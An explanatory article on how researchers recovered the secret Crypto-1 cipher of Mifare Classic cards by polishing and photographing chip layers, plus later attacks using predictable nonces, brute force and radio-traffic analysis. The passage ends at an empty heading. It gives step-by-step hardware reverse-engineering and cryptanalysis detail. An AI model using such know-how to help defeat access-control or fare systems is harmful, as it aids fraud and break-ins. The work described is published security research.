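# Recovering secret ciphers from chips by imaging their layers: Mifare Classic and later cases

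## Secret ciphers, secret keys and the ways a hidden design comes out

A secret cipher, also called a proprietary cipher, is an encryption algorithm whose maker does not publish its design. Companies have put such ciphers into the chips of bus tickets, door badges, cordless phones and car keys. Anyone can buy these products and try to recover the design. One way is to remove the chip's layers one at a time (delayering), photograph each through a microscope and work out the circuit from the pictures. The best-known case is the Mifare Classic, a contactless card for doors and fares. Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered its cipher, Crypto-1, largely from photographs (*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, 2008). The case is relevant to any hardware whose protection depends on outsiders not knowing how it works, including proposed mechanisms in AI chips that would enforce rules against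 the owner's wishes.

### Keys and algorithms

An encrypting chip combines an algorithm with a key. The algorithm is a procedure that is the same in every unit of the product, and the key is a number the procedure uses, which can differ from card to card. If a thief learns the key of one bus pass, the operator can block that pass or write a new key into it. Replacing an exposed algorithm requires new chips, because the factory builds it into every card and reader.

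The distinction is a little less clear in real systems, where one leaked key can expose many cards. Nohl and colleagues noted that cards in one system may share a key so that offline readers don't have to handle many different ones. In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Starbug and Nohl (2008) recommended deriving each user's key from a single master key, but whoever extracts that master key can open every card in the system. Such a leak is serious for the operator, although the leaked secret is still only a number. Knowing the algorithm alone doesn't open any cards, but it lets outsiders look for weaknesses, and the damage depends on how many they find and how long the keys are.

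In *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) distinguished between keeping a cipher secret and keeping its key secret. He listed six requirements for an army's cipher. Three concern convenience: the cipher should work by telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The first requirement is that the system be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics, and the third is that correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it at will. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. By secrecy he meant that of the system's material part, such as tables, codebooks and machines, and he expressly excluded the key.

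Even without traitors, he wrote, a secret system held by enough people may be compromised in any engagement in which one of them takes part. He wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. He also separated a cipher for a brief exchange between a few people from one that many commanders must use indefinitely because they cannot change their conventions at will. The cipher in a card chip with more than a billion units in circulation is an extreme case of the second kind. He thought it essential that keys could be changed at will, but he was less confident than his modern followers tend to be that they would be, and he warned against counting on it in a long campaign.

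The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that everything else, including the algorithm, "should be considered public knowledge". A maker can still keep its design secret and satisfy the principle, as long as the system stays secure if the design becomes known.

### Why makers keep designs secret

The first reason given for using a secret cipher on a cheap card is cost. Engineers measure a circuit's size in gate equivalents, the number of two-input NAND gates (a basic logic element) that would fill the same area. Crypto-1 takes about 400. When Nohl and colleagues wrote, the smallest known circuit for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a published cipher, took 3,400, and cards with larger keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much as the Mifare Classic, which cost half a euro. This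 explains why a company would design its own small cipher, but not why it would keep the design secret. The same researchers pointed to a published cipher, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, that would fit in roughly twice the area of Crypto-1, though it would run about ten times slower.

Secrecy also gives a company commercial control, because rivals who cannot read a design cannot make compatible products without a licence. Nintendo's 10NES program, which locked its game console to approved cartridges, let the company "exact licensing fees", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc.*

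The argument that secrecy delays attackers has more merit than critics of secrecy usually allow. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept the ciphers of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, undisclosed from the mid-1990s on the ground that obscurity is also a form of security, according to Crypto Museum. Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* reports that the British government had made "strong recommendations" to keep them secret. ETSI decided to publish them only in 2023, after Dutch researchers had found flaws, according to iTnews' *ETSI to publish TETRA cryptography algorithms*. Crypto-1 stayed undisclosed for 14 years. In both cases secrecy lasted a long time, but it shut out friendly reviewers for just as long, while products with the flaws continued to ship.

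*All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a talk by Midnight Blue, the firm that examined TETRA, lists more than a dozen secret designs that fared badly, in mobile phones, satellite phones, access cards and DVDs. The list can only include designs that became public, and nobody has a matching list of those that stayed secret.

### A cipher small enough to run by hand

Many of these designs are stream ciphers. A stream cipher produces a stream of bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message bit by bit, usually by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying XOR with the same keystream again recovers the message. In *Stream Ciphers*, Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996) explained that stream ciphers generally need simpler hardware than ciphers that work on whole blocks, and that few complete designs had been published openly, partly because most of those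 in use were proprietary.

The usual component is a linear feedback shift register (LFSR), a row of bits that shifts one place per step and takes in a new bit at the empty end. Menezes and colleagues give a four-bit example. If the bits are a, b, c and d from left to right, the circuit computes a XOR d at each step, shifts the bits one place to the right, dropping the old d, and puts the computed bit in on the left.

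The register starts at 0110. Both a and d are 0, so the new bit is 0 and the register becomes 0011. Now a is 0 and d is 1, so the new bit is 1 and the register becomes 1001. Next, a and d are both 1, so the new bit is 0 and the register becomes 0100. After 15 steps, the register has passed through every combination except 0000 and is back at 0110.

The bits that drop off the right-hand end would make an insecure keystream if used directly. They are the register's contents in order, so four of them reveal its whole state, and anyone who knows the feedback rule can compute the bits that follow. Designers therefore add a filter function, which computes each keystream bit from several register bits in a way that XOR alone cannot reproduce. A simple one for this example is d XOR (b AND c), where AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1.

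| Step | Register (a b c d) | b AND c | Keystream bit: d XOR (b AND c) | New bit for next step: a XOR d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The keystream begins 111001, so the message 110100 is sent over the air as 001101. A receiver with the same register and the same starting bits recovers the original message.

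In this toy cipher, the starting contents, 0110, are the key, and the feedback rule and the filter are the algorithm. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm has at most 15 keys to try, since a register full of zeros never changes. One who doesn't know it also faces 16 possible choices of feedback positions and 65,536 possible filters on four bits, or about a million designs in all. The hidden design is identical in every unit, so one person has to find it only once, but secrecy is tempting because it seems to add a lot of key length.

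### How the design sits in the chip

On a chip, the toy cipher would need four flip-flops (circuits that each hold one bit), two XOR gates, one AND gate and the wires between them. The transistors, which act as switches, are at the bottom of the chip, and a few of them together make a gate. The simplest gate is the inverter, a pair of transistors that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. IOActive's *Reverse-Engineering Custom Logic (Part 1)* (2008) begins its lesson in reading chips with the inverter. Designers usually place copies of standard cells, which are ready-made patterns for one logic function each, from a library instead of drawing each gate from scratch. Layers of metal wiring lie above the cells, connected to each other by small vertical links called vias.

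The Mifare Classic chip has six layers, and its several thousand gates come in only about 70 types. This repetition makes the chip much easier to read. Someone who has worked out what one XOR cell looks like can have software find all the others. Once all the gates are identified, tracing the wires produces a netlist, which is a list of the gates and the connections between them.

In a typical smartcard, the key is stored as electric charge in memory, while the cipher's feedback and filter functions are fixed patterns of cells and metal. A netlist therefore shows how the cipher works but does not contain the key. Nohl and colleagues argued that tamper-proofing can protect keys but does little to protect the algorithm, because the structure of the circuit survives. Starbug and Nohl concluded the same about chips that destroy themselves when opened, since the attacker loses only one key and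 can buy another chip.

### Black boxes, software and silicon

The cheapest way to recover a hidden algorithm is black-box analysis, in which the researcher works only from inputs and outputs and doesn't open the chip. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park reconstructed the German Lorenz cipher this way in the Second World War, without having the machine. A later team worked out the rest of the design of DST40, a Texas Instruments car-key cipher, from the chip's responses. Nohl and colleagues pointed out that both teams began with a rough idea of the cipher's structure.

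The toy cipher shows why that matters. Suppose an analyst can load any starting state and knows that the device is a four-bit register with a filter. The first keystream bit after each load is the filter's output for that state, so 16 loads give the complete filter, and the later bits reveal the feedback rule. To an analyst who doesn't know there is a register, the same bits are only a table of ones and zeros. With 48 bits instead of four, there are about 281 trillion states to load, so the analyst needs some regularity in the output to make progress, and a statistically sound cipher has none.

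If the cipher also exists as a program, an analyst can read it there. Nohl and colleagues put the mobile-phone ciphers A5/1 and A5/2 in this group, along with Hitag2 and KeeLoq from car remote controls. The analyst needs a copy of the code, from a computer or the memory of a small embedded processor, and a disassembler that turns that processor's machine code into readable instructions. Memory locks can prevent copying and encryption can make the copy useless, but the locks have a poor record. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) described chips whose lock an attacker could erase by focusing ultraviolet light on a single cell. Having no program at all is a much firmer obstacle, and Mifare Classic cards and readers ran the cipher entirely in circuitry. According to a talk transcript on Amara, makers of TETRA radios had to promise ETSI that they would protect the TETRA ciphers against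 extraction, and could also use silicon for that purpose.

Imaging a chip's layers can reveal a cipher without any prior knowledge of it, but it requires chips to destroy, a way to remove layers evenly, and a microscope that can resolve the features. Torrance and James (2009), in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, put the limit of optical microscopes at the 0.25-micrometre generation of chips; smaller features need an electron microscope. Tracing errors and deliberately disguised gates also make the work harder.

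Torrance and James worked for Chipworks, a Canadian company that sells this kind of analysis, and they treated circuit extraction as the method to use when documents and observation of the running device fail. In one of their jobs, extracting the circuit revealed the algorithm but not the keys. The chip had 12,000 gates of digital logic and communicated with the outside only in encrypted form. The team traced the entire circuit twice and compared the results to catch mistakes. They noticed a 56-bit register, simulated the netlist and saw that it carried out DES, an old published standard. To get the keys, they altered one connection on an intact chip with an ion beam and read the memory out through the chip's own test circuitry.

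### Chip analysis before 2008

Companies, governments and armed forces were taking chips apart long before the Mifare work, to spy, check security and pursue patent claims. Anderson and Kuhn reported that a Cambridge team had reverse-engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, that a job usually used up about six chips, and that several hundred laboratories worldwide had professional equipment. American law explicitly permits analyzing chip circuitry for teaching and evaluation.

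Nohl and colleagues claimed only to have published the first detailed description of how to recover a cryptographic function from silicon. Commercial and government laboratories rarely publish, so somebody may well have done it earlier. Before this work, outsiders lacked evidence that it could be done cheaply.

Atari's attempt to read the 10NES chip is a partial precedent. According to the US appeals court opinion in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (Rader, 1992), Atari first monitored the signals between console and cartridge in 1986, without success. Its analysts then peeled layers off the chips with chemicals and read them under a microscope, but still could not decipher enough of the program. In 1988 Atari's attorney obtained a copy of the program from the Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit over it. The analysts went back to the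 peeled chips, wrote out the ones and zeros by hand and used the copy to correct their errors. The case does not undercut the Mifare team's claim, because Atari was reading a stored program rather than a circuit of gates. The court held that peeling the chips to understand them was fair use, but that copying from the improperly obtained program was not.

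## Mifare Classic: reading the cipher from photographs of the chip

Karsten Nohl, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, and Henryk Plötz, a computer science student in Berlin, presented the first results on Crypto-1 on 28 December 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. In the programme entry for the talk, *Mifare* (Nohl and Plötz, 2007), they wrote only that they had analysed the card's hardware and found weaknesses in several parts of the cipher. Nohl wrote the software that read the pictures of the chip, and Plötz studied the radio traffic between card and reader. Jan Krissler, a member of the Chaos Computer Club known as Starbug, did the practical work on the chips, and David Evans, Nohl's adviser, co-wrote the 2008 paper.

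NXP, the former chip division of Philips, had sold over a billion Mifare Classic chips since 1994, though Courtois, in *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity*, put the number in circulation at about 200 million. In the slides for their December talk, Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) quoted the maker's promises of "approved authentication" and "advanced security levels". Outsiders knew that Crypto-1 was a stream cipher with a 48-bit key, but they didn't know its design and had no program to disassemble.

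The only publicly discussed attack was to try one key after another on a real card. In his diploma thesis, *Mifare Classic*, Plötz (2008) calculated that this would take about 223,000 years for a single key at 25 milliseconds per attempt. Someone who knew the algorithm could test keys on their own fast hardware, without the card. Because the key was so short, the card's security depended mostly on keeping the algorithm secret.

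### Polishing and photographing

The chip covers about one square millimetre. Memory takes up a quarter of it and the radio circuitry another quarter, leaving about half for digital logic, including the cipher. The team freed the chip by dissolving the plastic card in acetone for half an hour. Fuming nitric acid also works but is more dangerous to handle, and Plötz mentions that one can order bare chips instead.

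They then ground the chip down from the top with a polishing emulsion or very fine sandpaper, with a grain of 0.04 micrometres. This removes a layer about a micrometre thick within minutes, and they found it easier to control than chemical etching. A machine can do the polishing, but sandpaper and a steady hand are enough, and Starbug advised doing it "on your kitchen table" (slides of Nohl, 2008, in *Hardware Security*).

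Keeping the chip level during polishing is difficult. If a layer is one micrometre thick and the chip is a millimetre wide, a tilt of six hundredths of a degree makes one edge a whole layer deeper than the other, so a photograph of the surface shows different layers at the two edges. The team embedded the chip in a block of plastic to make it easier to hold straight, but accepted that some tilt would remain. They photographed several slanted cuts and combined the parts that showed the same layer. Plötz reports that they used about a dozen chips to make up for polishing errors and bad pictures.

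The team photographed the chip through an ordinary optical microscope at a magnification of 500, using a one-megapixel camera. According to Nohl's slides, each picture covered about 100 by 100 micrometres, so a pixel corresponds to roughly a tenth of a micrometre. Plötz reports about 20 pictures per polishing step. These figures don't quite fit together, since a square millimetre would take a hundred pictures of that size even without overlap. Either one of the figures is imprecise or the team did not photograph the whole chip at each step.

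The team joined the pictures with hugin, a free program for making panoramas. Such programs are designed for a camera that turns on the spot, but here the view moved sideways across a flat surface. They therefore limited the variation in viewing angle to about 0.1 degrees and marked a few matching points in each picture by hand. The finished images showed a cover layer with a few connections, three layers of wiring, a logic layer and, at the bottom, the transistors. Nohl compared the procedure to studying a building floor by floor, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Smart Is a Smart Card?* (2008).

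The microscope and camera cost less than $1,000. The University of Virginia (2008) contrasted this with the $100,000 to $500,000 that professional firms would charge for such a job. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, because a firm's fee covers its staff and the $1,000 excludes the researchers' time. Even so, any university with a microscope and a student willing to do the work could now do what had required a specialised laboratory.

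### Finding the gates

Plötz estimated that the chip had about 10,000 gates. Examining them one by one would have taken very long, so the team picked out one example of each of the roughly 70 gate types and used software to find the rest. The program compares each example, called a template, with every position in the image of the logic layer and calculates how well they match. It also tries rotated and mirrored versions, since designers place the same cell in different orientations.

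Nohl and colleagues searched for the largest gates first because a large gate, such as a flip-flop, can contain smaller ones. A program that began with the small gates would report the flip-flop's parts as separate gates.

The photographs varied in brightness and colour, and polishing had distorted some of the structures. For this reason the team measured agreement by normalised cross-correlation, a standard technique in image processing. Let f be the brightness of each pixel in a patch of the photograph and t the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the template, and let F and T be the averages of each. The score is

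r = Σ(f − F)(t − T) / √( Σ(f − F)² × Σ(t − T)² )

where the sums run over all the pixels. A score of 1 means that the patch has the same pattern as the template, 0 means that the two are unrelated, and −1 means that the patch is a negative of it.

A template of just four pixels might have brightnesses 2, 8, 8 and 2. The average is 5, so the differences from the average are −3, 3, 3 and −3. Elsewhere, in a patch of a dim picture with little contrast, the same gate might appear as 2, 5, 5 and 2. The average is then 3.5 and the differences are −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Multiplying each template difference by the matching patch difference gives 4.5, and the four products add up to 18, the top of the fraction. The squared differences add up to 36 for the template and 9 for the patch, and the square root of 36 × 9 is also 18, so the score is exactly 1.

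Ordinary cross-correlation would just multiply the brightnesses and add up the products. The table compares the two methods.

| Patch | Pixels | Sum of products | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template itself | 2 8 8 2 | 136 | 1 |
| Same gate, dim picture | 2 5 5 2 | 88 | 1 |
| Different gate, bright picture | 9 9 3 3 | 120 | 0 |
| Same gate, light growing stronger to the right | 2 9 10 5 | 166 | 0.94 |

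The simple sum gives the wrong gate in a bright picture a higher score than the right gate in a dim one. The normalised score corrects this because subtracting the average cancels overall brightness and dividing by the square root cancels contrast. It cannot completely cancel changes in light within a single gate, as the last row shows. The score then drops slightly but stays far above that of the wrong gate, so the program can still find the match if its threshold is a little below 1.

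Normalised cross-correlation takes more computation than the simple sum, but the team's MATLAB program still searched the whole chip in under ten minutes.

The program could find every copy of a gate without information about the gate's function. The team worked out the function of each type once, by hand, from the arrangement of its transistors. For example, Nohl's slides include a gate with four inputs whose output is 0 only when all four are 1. Such a gate is usually built with four transistors in a row between the output and the 0 volt supply, so the output can fall to 0 only if all four conduct. A circuit simulator can also work out a gate's function from its transistors, and an earlier project on complex custom chips had automated this step, but Nohl and colleagues thought the extra programming excessive for 70 types.

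### From a map of gates to a circuit

The team now had a map of the chip and had to find the cipher, which made up less than a tenth of the gates, according to the December slides. A stream cipher with a 48-bit key needs a register of at least 48 bits, so they looked for a long string of flip-flops. They also looked for XOR gates, which are common in ciphers and rare in ordinary control logic. Finally, they looked near the edge of the chip for an area with many internal connections and few to the rest of the chip, and found one in a corner. Next to the cipher was a circuit with an output but no input, which they took to be the random number generator.

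They then traced by hand the wires between the gates in this corner, through the three wiring layers. Nohl counted about 1,500 connections and called the work tedious and error-prone.

Nohl and colleagues looked for errors by checking connections more than once and by testing whether the reconstructed circuit had properties that a cipher should have. Crypto-1's filter function takes 20 bits from the register and feeds them to five small functions, whose outputs go into a sixth. They expected each small function to be balanced, meaning that it gives 1 for half of all possible inputs. An unbalanced function's output would reveal something about the register's contents.

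The filter of the toy cipher, d XOR (b AND c), is balanced in this sense. If someone follows the wrong wire and writes c in place of d, the result is c XOR (b AND c), which gives 1 for only a quarter of the inputs, so the test exposes the mistake. If they write a in place of b, the result is d XOR (a AND c), which is still balanced. The test misses this error, though a second look at the photograph would reveal it. Balance can therefore catch some mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the circuit was read correctly. Comparison with the behaviour of a real card is much stronger evidence, because most wiring errors would produce a different keystream.

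The team later wrote scripts to trace wires automatically and checked the results against the list they had made by hand. The scripts got more than 95% of the metal connections right, and a person could easily spot the errors by laying the result over the photograph. Nohl and colleagues called these tests preliminary and planned to repeat them with other chips, microscopes and users. Nohl was less careful in his slides from the same year, which describe tracing as "completely automated by now". At 95% accuracy, a person might still have to correct as many as 75 of 1,500 connections, though that is much less work than tracing them all.

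In *Deep Silicon Analysis*, Nohl and Starbug (2009) presented the procedure as a hardware version of disassembling software. They divided it into taking images, recognising gates and wires, and interpreting the resulting netlist. A program called Degate served as the disassembler.

### Experiments with the card and reader

Even a perfect netlist of that corner would not have been enough to imitate a card. The card sends the reader a random number, called a nonce, and each side then proves with encrypted replies that it knows the key. The key, the nonce and the card's ID number all go into the register before the keystream starts. The team had not traced the control logic that determines what goes in and when. Nohl and colleagues added that even with complete knowledge of the hardware, they would not have known which data the various memory cells held.

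They got the missing information from OpenPCD, an open-source reader. Harald Welte, who designed it with Milosch Meriac, wrote in *proprietary MiFARE [in]security finally falling* (2007) that they had built it and its companion OpenPICC to make this kind of research possible. OpenPCD contains an NXP reader chip with Crypto-1 built in, so the team could run the cipher before they understood it. They also controlled the software that instructed the chip.

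Plötz placed a card between the OpenPICC and OpenPCD boards. OpenPICC picked up what the reader sent without transmitting anything itself, OpenPCD passed on the card's replies, and a logic analyser recorded both. He could tell where encryption started because the check bits attached to each byte no longer matched the data.

The photographs suggested the next experiment by showing that the cipher's circuit had too few inputs to take in the ID and the key side by side. Plötz first checked whether the ID mattered by changing the program to give the reader chip a wrong ID. Authentication failed, so the ID mattered. The ID has 32 bits and the key has 48, but both must fit into a 48-bit register. Many different pairs of key and ID must therefore produce the same starting state, and a reader with the wrong key and the wrong ID could succeed if the two errors cancelled out.

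His first theory was that the card combined each ID bit with the key bit of the same number by XOR. If so, flipping both would change nothing. This worked for bits 0 to 4 and failed at bit 5. By trying more combinations he discovered that a change in key bit 5 required changes in ID bits 0 and 5, and that key bit 6 required ID bits 1 and 6. He then automated the search for the first 32 key bits. These are some of the results:

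| Key bit flipped | ID bits that must also flip | Feedback position revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | none |
| 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1, 6 | none |
| 9 | 0, 4, 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0, 1, 5, 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1, 2, 6, 11 | none |
| 12 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 12 | 12 |

The toy register explains the pattern. Its bits are a, b, c and d, it shifts to the right, and its feedback is a XOR d. Suppose it starts with a key in it, and the bits of an ID then enter one at a time, each XORed with the feedback bit. If the key bit in d is wrong, the first feedback bit is wrong too. Flipping the first ID bit cancels the error, and the wrong bit drops out of the register at the end of the step.

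If the key bit in a is wrong, it upsets the feedback immediately, because a is a feedback position, and again three steps later, when it reaches d. The experimenter must flip the first and fourth ID bits to cancel both errors. If the wrong key bit is in b or c, the first ID bit does not need to change. So any key bit that requires a change to the first ID bit sits at a feedback position. Plötz numbers the first ID bit 0, so every row of the table with a 0 in the second column also has an entry in the third.

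In this way Plötz found 13 of Crypto-1's 18 feedback positions without using the photographs of the wiring. The other five are too far from the end of the register for a wrong key bit to drop out before the 32 ID bits run out. The two methods complement each other neatly in the polynomial that Nohl and colleagues printed for the register:

x⁴⁸ + x⁴³ + x³⁹ + x³⁸ + x³⁶ + x³⁴ + x³³ + x³¹ + x²⁹ + x²⁴ + x²³ + x²¹ + x¹⁹ + x¹³ + x⁹ + x⁷ + x⁶ + x⁵ + 1

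Feedback position p in Plötz's table appears here as the exponent 48 − p. The exponents from 48 down to 19 came from his experiments, and the last five, from 13 to 5, came from the chip images.

Nohl and colleagues also calculated that the register goes through all 2⁴⁸ − 1 nonzero states before it repeats. They reported this as a property of the cipher, but it is also a good check on the wiring. A polynomial with an even number of terms is divisible by x + 1, so a register built on it cannot reach the maximum length. The printed polynomial has 19 terms, so one feedback wire too many or too few would have made the number even, and the calculation would have shown a shorter cycle.

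The recorded traffic between card and reader also supported what the photographs showed. Plötz repeatedly switched the reader off and on and recorded 27 authentications. In 12 of them the card sent the same 32-bit nonce, although two random 32-bit numbers would match only about once in four billion tries. The nonces repeated because the circuit with no input, which generates them, starts from the same state every time, so its output depends only on how long the card has had power. Plötz had at first suspected that his equipment was replaying old recordings. The predictable nonces were one of several weaknesses that made attacks on the card much easier.

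The photographs were still needed to recover the filter function, which combines 20 of the register's 48 bits into each bit of keystream. Plötz's trick of cancelling errors applies to the way data enters the register and does not reveal this function. Without the pictures, a researcher would have had to infer it from the output.

The team published the design in stages. The slides in December showed a 48-bit register, a random number generator and a box labelled f for the filter. Two days later, the cryptographer Ralf-Philipp Weinmann wrote in a mailing list post, *Philips/NXP/Mifare CRYPTO1 mostly reverse-engineered* (2007), that the group had recovered most of the cipher and that vendors would have to worry once the feedback and the filter became public. He had to ask Nohl privately to learn that the filter used 20 bits. The team published the filter's structure in March 2008 and the feedback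 polynomial that summer in its USENIX Security Symposium paper.

### From one card to every chip

Nohl and colleagues concluded that "any algorithm given to users in form of hardware can be disclosed," even where there is no software version and black-box analysis is infeasible. In his slides, Nohl put it more strongly: "Nothing can be hidden in silicon." He reasoned that a chip must contain everything it needs to work. He added that chips have a regular structure, which helps engineers design them, and that makers build in ways to read them back for debugging.

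The paper shows convincingly that an algorithm built into fixed gates and wires can be recovered, because the gates have to be on the chip and someone with good enough pictures can work out what they do. A single success was also enough to refute the belief that a cipher is safe from people with little money if it exists only in hardware. But the paper also concludes that the work is cheap and that large chips are potential targets. Those are claims about cost, and the Mifare Classic is about as favourable a case for them as one could choose.

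Size alone is probably not much of an obstacle. At the same density, the team's program would take about 17 hours to search a chip of 100 square millimetres for known gates, instead of ten minutes, and recovering one cipher from a large chip would not require tracing all its wires. Knowing where to look is harder. The team was looking for a 48-bit register and XOR gates, and found them in a corner with few connections to anything else. A designer could remove that shortcut by spreading the cipher among other logic. Tracing errors also matter more outside a cipher, because ordinary control logic need not be balanced, so the statistical test would not apply.

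Transistor density is a more serious limit. Skorobogatov reports in *Video Imaging of Silicon Chips* that when transistors are 0.25 micrometres or smaller, a microscope aimed at the chip's surface shows almost nothing. This does not rule out the Mifare method at that size, because polishing removes the upper layers that block the view. But the $1,000 microscope is a poor guide to the cost of the same job on a newer chip that needs an electron microscope.

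The Mifare Classic had its whole algorithm in the wiring, but the general claim also has to cover chips that store part of an algorithm in memory, for example as a table of values that the circuit looks up. Photographs of the gates would then show how the chip reads the table but not what is in it. Nohl says in his slides that all data and programs are "available on the chip", which is true in that they are physically present, but extracting them requires techniques that the Mifare work did not use.

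The card had no added obscurity or tamper-proofing. Nohl and colleagues believed their approach would still be feasible if the circuit were disguised, but said they did not know how much effort this would add. Nohl was again more confident in his slides, which say that dummy cells make the work "harder, but not impossible", though he had no disguised chip to support this. By December 2008 the group had traced about 2,000 connections for a second cipher, from cordless phones. This makes it less likely that their success with the Mifare Classic was a fluke, but it doesn't show whether the method works on disguised circuits.

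Starbug and Nohl thought that the hardware security modules in cash machines, which use secret algorithms to protect master keys, could also be broken, but that this would usually cost more than $100,000. That is too much to spend on evading bus fares, but a criminal group that wants a bank's master key could afford it.

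## Mifare Classic: what followed once the cipher was known

Once outsiders could read Crypto-1, they found it weaker than even its short key suggests. The feedback into its 48-bit register is linear, meaning that each new bit is an XOR of earlier ones. The cipher's only nonlinear part is the filter function, which reads 20 of the register's bits. Nohl and colleagues called the linear feedback a serious weakness by the standards of 2008.

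In return, the designers got a small, fast circuit. It generates 128 bits of keystream in 1.2 milliseconds at the card's clock rate of 106 kHz. The smallest AES circuit of the time took about 10 milliseconds to process a 128-bit block and occupied more than eight times the area.

### Trying every key

A brute-force attack tests every possible key against a recorded exchange between card and reader. To estimate how long this would take, Nohl and colleagues built the cipher on FPGAs, which are chips with circuits that the user can reconfigure. Six copies of Crypto-1 fit on one FPGA, and an array of 64 FPGAs could try all the keys in under 50 minutes. The arithmetic is as follows:

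- 2⁴⁸ is about 281 trillion keys.
- 64 FPGAs with six copies each make 384 copies, so each copy has to test about 733 billion keys.
- 50 minutes is 3,000 seconds, so each copy tests about 244 million keys per second.

Each copy works on several keys at once and finishes one per clock tick, so the figure implies a clock of about 244 MHz, which is realistic for such a chip. On average, the right key turns up in half the time a full search takes. A single FPGA would need up to 53 hours for a full search. The full array tries keys more than two billion times faster than Plötz estimated was possible on a real card.

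### Random numbers that repeat

A nonce protects an authentication only if it is new each time, because otherwise an attacker can reuse a recording of an earlier one. The card takes its 32-bit nonces from a second shift register, which has only 16 bits. The first half of each nonce therefore determines the second, and there are only 65,535 possible nonces instead of 4.3 billion. The sequence repeats after about 0.6 seconds.

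The register restarts from the same state at every power-up, so Nohl and colleagues could make the card repeat a nonce by controlling the timing. They also got the reader chip to repeat its numbers.

An attacker can exploit this flaw without knowing the cipher. The toy cipher's keystream, 111001, turned the message 110100 into 001101. If the sender uses the same keystream to encrypt a second message, 101010, the result is 010011. XORing the two encrypted messages gives 011110, which is also the XOR of the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. An eavesdropper who knows the first message can XOR it with 011110 to read the second.

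*A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008), from Radboud University in Nijmegen, describes an attack that used the repeating nonces. Crypto-1 was still secret, which protected the key, but the attack recovered some of the data in the card's memory. According to *The Fall of a Tiny Star* (Garcia and Jacobs, 2016), the attack could read and change a card's contents but could not open a door, because it did not defeat the authentication.

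### One table for every card

Plötz had shown by experiment that the card mixes its key and its ID by XOR alone, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. For any card ID, exactly one key produces a given starting state of the cipher. An attacker can therefore calculate the responses of all 2⁴⁸ keys for a single ID and use the results against every card. This works only if the attacker also controls the nonces, which the weak random numbers make possible.

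A complete list would take up 1,500 terabytes, or about five bytes per key. Nohl and colleagues proposed rainbow tables instead, which store only the two ends of long chains of calculations and recompute the middle when needed. A few terabytes would then be enough to find a key in minutes. The same table would work on every bus pass, so it might pay for itself. If the card had mixed the ID and key in a more complicated way, the attacker would have needed a new table for each ID, which would be too expensive for a bus pass.

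### Recovering the cipher from radio traffic

The Radboud group, led by Bart Jacobs, then recovered the whole cipher without opening a chip, finishing on 3 March 2008. Its members had been developing the Ghost, a programmable device that imitates a card and costs about €40, since 2004. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) credit Nohl and Plötz's talk the previous December with stimulating their work.

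They used the Ghost with a reader they controlled, so they could choose the key, the card ID and the card's nonce. By choosing the right values, they could put any 48-bit pattern into the reader's register. Many readers accepted 48-bit nonces instead of 32-bit ones, which made this easier. They were then in the same position as the analyst described earlier, who can load any state into the toy register and read the filter's output.

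The reader first uses the keystream to encrypt its own nonce, so the group saw the filter's output XORed with an unknown bit. But the reader's random numbers were so poor that it produced the same nonce after every restart, which kept the unknown bit the same. The group could therefore tell that the filter's output had changed whenever the encrypted bit changed, and this helped them expose the cipher.

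To find out which register bits the filter reads, the group flipped one bit at a time and watched the output. They found that it reads every second bit from 9 to 47, counting from 0. They then guessed that the filter combines these 20 bits as Hitag2's filter does, with five functions that each take four bits and feed a sixth. Hitag2 is another NXP cipher, and its description was already on the internet.

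To test the guess, they tried all 16 combinations of four neighbouring inputs while keeping everything else fixed. If the guess was right, the 16 responses should be either all the same or half zeros and half ones. For one setting of the other bits, the responses were 0000110111010011. For another they were 1111001000101100, the exact opposite, and for a third they were all 1. The sixth function therefore passes on the small function's result, inverts it or ignores it, depending on the other four results. The first set of responses is the small function's complete table, apart from a possible inversion that makes no difference.

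Hitag2 saved the group time but was probably not essential. A filter with 20 known inputs has only 2²⁰, or about a million, input combinations. At the five to 35 sessions per second that the group achieved in its later attacks, measuring every combination would take between eight hours and two and a half days, or longer if the reader had to restart each time. It would have been harder to guess that the device contained a shift register with a filter.

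The December talk had supplied that information, which came partly from the photographs. But anyone who suspected that the two ciphers were related could have guessed the same structure from Hitag2. NXP also sold reader chips that ran the cipher on inputs of the buyer's choice, and someone who knew roughly what to look for could use them to work out the filter. Keeping the cipher secret therefore depended less on the chip's circuitry being hard to read than the imaging work implies. Imaging was still the more general method, since it would have worked on a cipher with no published relative. It also came first. No outsider had published the design by either method in the previous 14 years, and the talk showed other researchers that it was worth trying to recover.

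### A key in under a second

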